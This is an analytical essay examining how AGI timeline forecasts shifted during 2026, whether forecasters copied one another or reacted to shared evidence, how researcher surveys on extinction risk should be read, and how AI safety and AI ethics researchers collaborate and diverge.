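The formula also applies to forecasting methods. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating to an automated coder gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, relying partly on his own guesses, so they count as fewer than three independent methods. The team also acknowledged that a wish to confirm existing views might have affected its choices.

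The formula can't show whether a correlation comes from copying or from common evidence. The difference hardly matters for deciding how far to trust a consensus, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a community thinks badly.

### Whether forecasters were following each other in early 2026

There is a strong case that forecasts moved together in the first months of 2026 because forecasters saw the same evidence. Three companies had recently released systems that scored higher than earlier ones on METR's measure, and many programmers had started using AI agents. Within nine months of its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Even a forecaster who had seen no one else's forecasts would have had good reason to predict an earlier date for AGI.

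There are also traces of copying. Commenting on the AI Futures Project update, one researcher used the two published forecasts to describe their own timelines, placing them between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. The researcher withdrew this after checking the numbers. Their expected date for automated coding was close to Lifland's, and their date for AI that beats top experts at everything was later. In August Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for AI's usefulness to programmers than the data alone suggested to him, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. This made his forecast more cautious, so deference within the safety community doesn't always make forecasts more alarming.

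Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that parts of his much-praised 2021 forecast came from extending trends in Ajeya Cotra's work. Cotra's biological anchors also informed many of the community's AGI dates. Forecasters who cite both Kokotajlo's record and Cotra's research are therefore relying partly on the same material.

### How the recent forecasts turned out

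If forecasters had raised their expectations only because of one another's excitement, they should have overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted at the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Most of them followed AI Digest, a site about AI progress, and their outlook was typical of the safety community. Half expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

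| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
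| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted the results of technical tests well, but they expected about half the revenue that the companies reached and over three times as much public concern as there was. People who spend their time with others who worry about AI would be likely to overestimate public concern, and the error resembles the misjudgments of outside opinion described earlier. The low revenue forecast is hard to blame on an excitable community. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the rest, but were about as accurate overall.

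LEAP's panelists come from a wider range of backgrounds and made more cautious forecasts. In December 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving only five problems out of fifteen, but matching the 2030 forecast so early still suggests the forecast was too low.

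Respondents to the spring 2026 survey forecast the length of the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median, and nearly eight months remained for AI to exceed the other two. The experts' median implied that this length would double about every seven months from April, much slower than the doubling times of four months and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland, respectively, had settled on a few weeks before.

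In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists predicted. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, and AI did so in September 2026.

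Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that critics had called science fiction, underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd added that forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now were right.

Todd chose the questions in the review, and on most of them whoever expected the fastest progress scores best. But Todd's explanation of the error is believable. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster improvement that began in 2024 would last or fade, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the two outcomes. Others looking at the same graph could easily have made the same compromise independently.

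Superforecasters, AI experts and safety-minded newsletter readers have different friends and reputations to protect, yet all of them underestimated revenue or performance on important tests. Copying within one community cannot easily produce an error that several communities share, so the low forecasts probably came mostly from relying on the same past record, which turned out to be a poor guide. However, the 2022 tournament's accuracy check had already found an error in the same direction, so forecasters who knew about it and kept forecasting too low were slow to learn from it.

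### Two weeks in November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its own models. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), describes the method. METR spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It found that an index combining scores from many tests had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

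Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, named the study as the biggest reason for their new forecasts. They calculated that using AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches METR's figures (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. That month he had also given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. Now every author thought such an AI was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would follow before 2028.

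An outcome with a probability below 4% should cause a large revision, and the team supported its revision with several further calculations, most of which gave dates in 2027. Several of these calculations share a starting point, either METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about its own staff.

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Patel revised that forecast on November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), and now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel cited METR's study and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, but put most weight on mathematics, where AI had gone in two years from struggling with school competitions to solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Patel argued that AI research resembles the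 kind of mathematics AI does best, because both reward persistence and combining known ideas, and a computer can check the result.

This argument can be judged on its merits, but Patel was not an independent observer. In the essay, Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on significant parts of it, and describes three months of debating the question with other people. Patel's forecast therefore should not be counted as a second full opinion alongside the AI Futures Project's.

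Three days later, Paul Christiano said on Patel's podcast that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already shortening his own timelines, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview "adds further fuel to this process". With an openness about deference that is rare among forecasters, he explained that Christiano is one of the most respected and qualified people in the field, so his words "carry considerable weight".

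Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of these revisions but found their timing odd. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) asked what people had expected METR to find, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their faster pace for months. On this view, many forecasters were making revisions they should have made earlier. Mowshowitz also worried that some had now overshot, and put the chance of an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

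Waiting was defensible. AI companies profit when people believe that progress is fast, so confirmation of their claims by an outside body is new information. But METR removed from the public version the specific evidence for one of its main conclusions, that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. Readers who accepted that conclusion were deferring to METR, though with good reason.

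Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had the same evidence and moved much less. In a debate with Kokotajlo published on November 27 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI had earlier used Erdil and Lifland to illustrate how people can agree about future test scores and still disagree about timelines, because they differ over how much can be inferred from the scores about progress toward full automation.

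### What would separate copying from common evidence

The most useful missing data for November 2026 are dated forecasts comparing people who had read METR's study but not the AI Futures Project's reaction with people who had read both. All the forecasters would need to use the same fixed definition of AGI and give both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's opinions into account. If only the all-things-considered view moved, they were following others.

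A long enough series of forecasts would allow a proper test for slow updating. A forecaster whose change in one quarter helps predict their change in the next is not using all the available evidence. Copying becomes the better explanation if one person's changes regularly predict someone else's a few weeks later, even after accounting for when each of them saw the news.

LEAP's spring survey may already contain a small natural experiment. METR published its Mythos figure while the survey was still open, so some panelists may have answered before it and others after. A difference between the two groups would show how much the figure changed panelists' forecasts before a consensus about it had formed, although late respondents may also differ from the rest in other ways.

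The institute could avoid that problem by randomly assigning panelists to see a new METR result without any forecasts, other panelists' revised forecasts without the result, both, or neither. If the result alone changed panelists' forecasts about as much as both together, social influence would not be needed to explain the shared swings. If seeing other panelists' forecasts alone changed them nearly as much, forecasters reacting to one another could account for a large part of any swing.

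## Surveys of AI researchers and the two clusters of opinion

Most AI researchers never publish a forecast, so the forecasts in the public debate may not represent the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the field more widely by contacting researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Critics have argued most about the 2023 survey, which was larger.

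### One small number in four wordings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the surveys of 2022 and 2023. In 2022 they contacted authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people responded. In 2023 they added four more venues and contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 (roughly 15%) responded.

Respondents in 2023 were asked two questions about disaster. For one, they had to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they had to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of this second question, chosen at random.

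| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. On the general version of the question, the mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

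The 10% in the last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording affected timelines even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

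The median probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If worry had spread through the field by imitation, the figure should have risen as the AI safety community became more prominent. Evidence available to everyone didn't move it either. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. One explanation is that people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out. If so, the median shows that few researchers are confident of safety, but little about how they would answer after careful thought.

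### What the questions assume, and who answers them

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that the questions presuppose the risk. The complaint applies to the "extremely bad" question, which assumes that superhuman machines will exist. A researcher might think there is a 25% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and a 20% chance of disaster if they do. Their overall estimate of disaster would be 5%, but they would answer 20%.

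The other three questions contain no such assumption, and their medians are at least as high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw extinction mentioned, even as an example. Respondents were also free to answer zero. But people who are asked for the probability of extinction still learn that someone takes the possibility seriously, and none of these replies removes that effect.

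A second objection is that worried researchers have more reason to take part. Suppose that 40% of respondents give at least 10%, and that people with this view are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share of the field, s, then satisfies

3s / (3s + 1 − s) = 0.4, so s ≈ 18%.

Even a skew that large would leave nearly one researcher in five at 10% or more.

AI Impacts tried to keep the skew small. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit because of the extinction questions. Some groups were underrepresented, but this biased the results in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but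 they gave higher extinction estimates.

The best check for self-selection uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so people with a cause to promote are not responsible for the median. The mean is less reliable because it depends heavily on the minority with very high estimates, and so on how many of them chose to reply.

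The answer format may matter more than who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, and that it knows of no other study that found the effect.

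The reply deals with rounding but not with anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have just seen. A box for percentages may raise answers, and the lightning example may lower them. A researcher who has never tried to estimate the risk may also have no settled number for either format to distort.

### Asking what worries people most

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They did not ask for probabilities because they think that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for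 misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Since one answer could fall into several categories, all five together cover at most 12%, which is still a small minority.

The result is compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilization and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Support for caution also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who puts the risk at 5%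 could easily agree, as could someone who is mainly worried about jobs.

Selection is at least as serious a problem here. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

### How Field found two worldviews

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the work.

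Field based the questions on 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Field had the language model Claude extract their main objections, then turned the nine most common themes into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then linked each pair of statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25.

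Three beliefs tended to go together: that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Field called this combination the "controllable tool" view. People who held it also tended to want AGI sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The "uncontrollable agent" view combined two beliefs: that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

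These are clusters of statements, and Field did not sort the respondents into groups. Traits can be correlated without dividing people into separate kinds. Tall people, for example, tend to have long arms and large feet, but most people are close to average height.

The two worldviews overlap in Field's own data. About 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract says 78%), and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements, one from each worldview. The statements are compatible, since a researcher who puts the risk at 1% may think that it deserves attention and that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating. For the same reason, the 77% figure is weak evidence of how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

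The comparisons between professions rest on very few people. Field's averages for safety researchers are all whole numbers divided by seven, and those for industry staff are whole numbers divided by fourteen, so the groups evidently had seven and fourteen members. The safety researchers differed sharply from the rest. Their average rating for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among industry staff.

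### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Part of the evidence is that many respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

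People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap looks larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with that term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

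That 15% is about four of roughly 25 people. None of the four were among the seven safety researchers, whose average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, as seems likely, excluding them raises the share from 15% to a little over 20%. Part of the gap therefore comes from a handful of people whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship.

Even a strong link would have several possible explanations. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, worried people may seek out the arguments, or people may join a community and pick up its vocabulary and beliefs together. Familiarity with the vocabulary is also a poor measure of understanding. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew that term. Yudkowsky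 coined the most obscure phrase on the list, "coherent extrapolated volition", and anyone who recognizes it has probably spent time among his readers.

The larger AI Impacts sample also suggests that familiarity matters little, since people who had barely thought about superhuman machines had the same median estimate as everyone else. At the Harvard talk described earlier, newcomers and self-described experts began with similar estimates.

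Field ran a small experiment on exposure, in which respondents read one of four randomly chosen passages and then rated the nine statements again. The passages were the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A clear account of the argument should have had some effect if ignorance were the main source of skepticism, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large one.

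A better study would measure understanding and membership in the AI safety community separately. To test understanding, researchers could ask people to find the weak step in an argument for AI risk and state the best objection to it. A concerned expert and a skeptic would both grade the answers. To measure membership, researchers could ask people how many of their friends work on AI safety and which forums they read. If concern comes from understanding, then among people with no ties to the community, those with high scores should be more worried than those with low scores. If it comes from membership, concern should rise with the number of friends in the field, and scores should add little to the prediction.

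That comparison still couldn't show which came first, so the researchers would also need an experiment on people with no ties to either camp. They could randomly assign some people to study the arguments alone, with the jargon and famous names removed, and others to spend the same number of hours socializing with safety researchers without discussing the arguments. A third group could do both and a fourth neither, and the researchers could follow up with everyone after six months. They should run the same experiment with skeptics' arguments and skeptics' company. If spending time with either side moves people toward that side regardless of what they have read, the vocabulary mostly shows which group someone belongs to.

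### Two camps or one broad spread

Two real camps and one broad spread of opinion can produce the same summary figures. Field's respondents gave the "tools without goals" statement an average of 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.07, and 37% agreed with it. Both of these invented sets of answers match all three figures:

| Answer | One broad spread | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 7% | 1% |
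| Disagree | 25% | 40% |
| Neutral | 31% | 22% |
| Agree | 29% | 26% |
| Strongly agree | 8% | 11% |

A broad spread of opinion has most people near the middle and fewer toward the ends, whereas two camps leave a dip in the middle.

Combining several statements gives a better test. Suppose there are two camps of equal size, and that people's answers to different statements are correlated only because of the camp they belong to. Let d be the gap between the camps' average answers, and s the standard deviation within each camp. The correlation between two statements is then

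r = (d/2)² / ((d/2)² + s²).

If answers within each camp follow a bell curve, a chart of one statement shows two humps only when d is more than twice s, which requires a correlation above 0.5. At 0.25, the lowest correlation that Field counted as a link, d is only 1.15 times s and the camps merge into a single hump. Averaging each person's answers to five such statements, after reversing the scores of those worded the opposite way, shrinks the scatter within each camp by a factor of √5. The gap is then about 2.6 times the scatter, and two humps appear. If opinions instead vary along a single range, the averages still form one hump. Field's data would allow this test, though with 111 people a shallow dip could easily be due to chance.

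Existing evidence leans toward a broad spread of opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% had ambiguous views, 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were skeptical and 0.2% were indifferent. The statistical method assumes distinct groups exist and will divide even a smooth spread into groups, so the number of groups means little. But if the field were split between enthusiasts and pessimists, the largest group should not be people who partly agree with both.

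The AI Impacts results show the same mixture. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Belief that AGI is coming doesn't separate researchers neatly into two clusters either. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others both to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry and to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

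Extinction estimates are harder to interpret, because a skewed spread of answers can resemble a large calm camp and a small frightened one. If three-quarters of researchers said 5% and the rest said 50%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.25%, almost exactly the figures for the general question. But then only a quarter would have given 10% or more, whereas at least 41% did on each of the three direct questions, according to figures from the paper that the science news site IFLScience quoted. So either many researchers gave answers between the two extremes, or the camps are less simple than this.

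Whether opinion appears to form two clusters also depends on the scale. On an ordinary percentage scale, estimates of 0.001% and 1% look almost identical, although they differ by a factor of a thousand. Some skeptics' estimates in the 2023 forecasting study differed by that much. A logarithmic scale separates such estimates, but people tend to give round answers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and the resulting spikes can look like clusters. The evidence for two clusters would be sound only if the same division appeared on both scales and on questions that don't ask for a number.

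The public debate can look split into two camps even if the field is not, because people with views near either extreme are easier to notice and recruit. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 2023 participants for their opposing views, so the gap between them doesn't show how many people hold views in between. Before the Harvard talk, the audience's median was already about ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to the wording of their question.

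## The divide between AI safety and AI ethics research

Two communities that study the harms of AI have stayed visibly separate, even though AI researchers as a whole may not form two clusters of opinion. AI safety researchers try to make advanced systems reliable and keep them under human control, and many of them worry about extinction. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that people already suffer, such as discriminatory decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions for data labelers. Many of them doubt extinction scenarios or give them low priority, but unlike accelerationists, they generally want stronger regulation.

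In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the dispute partly to different ideas about what goes wrong with AI. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified goal, which could become disastrous in a more capable system, while ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions that build and use AI and the inequalities that their software reproduces.

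The best-known objection from AI ethics is that extinction scenarios are speculative and improbable, and that they draw money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, often members of marginalized groups. This objection combines a factual claim with a judgment about priorities, and a researcher could share the judgment without thinking extinction improbable. It also assumes that the two causes compete for a fixed pool of resources, which may be false if alarm about AI draws attention to all its harms. A common complaint from AI safety is that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on.

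### How many collaborations cross the divide

Roytburg and Miller studied whether the two communities work together. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics and security of AI. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

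Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms. Papers with only safety terms were "pure safety", those with only ethics terms were "pure ethics", and the remaining 9.5%, which had both, were "mixed". They scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers in the set. The collaboration analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

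The terms define both sides broadly. The safety list includes "validation", "explainability" and "human feedback", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "deepfakes". Some of those classed as safety researchers may therefore test image classifiers and have never thought much about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations, meaning pairs of authors who share at least one paper, stay within one side. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. It seems odd that the overall rate is higher than both, but a collaboration across the divide lowers both sides' rates and counts only once in the total. All three percentages fit this breakdown:

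| Collaboration | Share of all collaborations |
|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 46.9% |
| Ethics with ethics | 36.2% |
| Safety with ethics | 16.9% |

The breakdown has no category for mixed authors, although they make up 51% of the authors with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of them to the nearer side. If authors had paired up at random, with each side as active as it really was, about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one side. The actual figure is far higher, but some of the difference comes from how the authors were labeled.

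### How the labels build in part of the result

An author's label is based on the same papers that are used to count their collaborations. When two people write a safety paper together, both become more likely to be labeled safety researchers, and therefore to have the same label.

Suppose that researchers have no preference between the two subjects and toss a coin before each paper. Everyone writes three papers and belongs to whichever side has at least two of them. Consider two people who have written one paper together, on safety. Each needs only one more safety paper out of their other two, which has a probability of 75%. The chance that they end up on the same side is

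0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

The chance should be 50%, since nobody in this example prefers one side. If the pair wrote two of their three papers together, it is 75%, and if they wrote all three together, it is 100%.

Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors and, separately, by rewiring the links between authors. The real network was more divided than the random ones in both tests. But both methods break the connection between an author's label and the papers it was based on, so the coin-tossers' network would also look more divided than the random ones.

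The stricter labels have the same problem in an extreme form. A "pure safety" author and a "pure ethics" author can never have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Anyone who collaborates across the divide is labeled "mixed".

Shuffling works well when labels such as race don't depend on who collaborates with whom. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) uses it to study race and gender in computer science, and finds that White, East Asian and Indian researchers each collaborate with their own group more than chance would predict. Roytburg and Miller could make their labels similarly independent by labeling each member of a pair only from papers that the two did not write together. The coin-tossers would then match 50% of the time, and any excess in the real data would be a genuine preference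 for one's own side.

### The people who connect the two sides

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but in their detailed results this figure refers to authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the 5% of authors with the most collaborators. They then removed the most connected authors and measured again.

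| Authors removed | Chains through the top 5%: real network | With labels shuffled | With links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With random labels the top 5% carry almost as many of the chains, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics. In any network where a few people have many collaborators, most short routes run through them. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 papers by social science doctoral students, reports that AI safety itself depends on a small group of researchers with several affiliations. Roytburg and Miller also say that the links across the divide are unusually fragile and decay much faster than in the random networks, but their own figures show the smallest fall in the real network, at 37 points, compared with 39 with shuffled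 labels and 59 with rewired links.

Removing the 400 most connected authors reduced the share of collaborations that crossed the divide from 16.9% to 9.3%. Well-connected researchers seem to work across the divide more than others. Part of the change may again come from the labels, because the remaining authors have probably written fewer papers, so each shared paper has more influence on which side they are assigned to.

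Among author pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics researcher, which is also hard to reconcile with the two communities being isolated from each other.

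### What is normal in other fields

Researchers in many fields tend to work with people in their own subject. Bellotti, Kronegger and Guadalupi (2016), in *The evolution of research collaboration within and across disciplines in Italian Academia*, studied joint research projects rather than papers. The Italian ministry assigns every academic to one of several hundred sub-disciplines, and only 0.8% of the funded scientists changed theirs in ten years. Interdisciplinary projects became less common in every discipline between 2001 and 2010, possibly because public funding shrank. Researchers may therefore keep to their own subjects for reasons unrelated to distrust.

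Young fields that mix several disciplines are a closer match. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, examined 2,860 authors who write about teams of people and AI systems. Collaboration was 70 times more likely between people in the same subject area, and 967 times more likely between people at the same institution. Evans, Lambiotte and Panzarasa (2010), in *Community Structure and Patterns of Scientific Collaboration in Business and Management*, found that institution and distance strongly affected collaboration among British management scholars, but found only partial support for the idea that these scholars choose partners in their own specialty. If safety and ethics researchers mostly work in different laboratories, that could produce much of the divide even if nobody avoids the other side. Roytburg and Miller did not adjust for where people work.

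*Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Co-Authorship Networks at Multiple Scales* (Feng and Kirkley, 2020), a study of 2,022 authors who work on AI in education, found that the field's diversity came from individuals who had published in several disciplines, not from partnerships between people with different backgrounds. AI safety and ethics may be connected in the same way, by the many authors who work on both.

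### What the two communities write about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the content of 3,550 papers, sorted into ethics and safety by origin instead of by keyword. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and other researchers. One of the two authors read every title and abstract and assigned up to three risks and three remedies to each paper.

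Each side studied some topics that the other largely ignored. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to AI's environmental impact, the use of algorithms to manage workers, or people's ability to contest automated decisions. Safety researchers were nearly alone in studying AI systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with one another. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in their research, which safety researchers almost never did.

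The two communities' work also overlapped considerably. Both studied misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would help hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted to prevent the failure. The two groups' papers have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. AI writing tools that make prose more uniform may explain some of this.

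Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the communities can deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers avoid the dispute, for example by saying they only do technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, both sides attend the same conferences but pursue separate agendas. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor critical bridging but concede that confrontation may be more useful where compromise would weaken AI governance.

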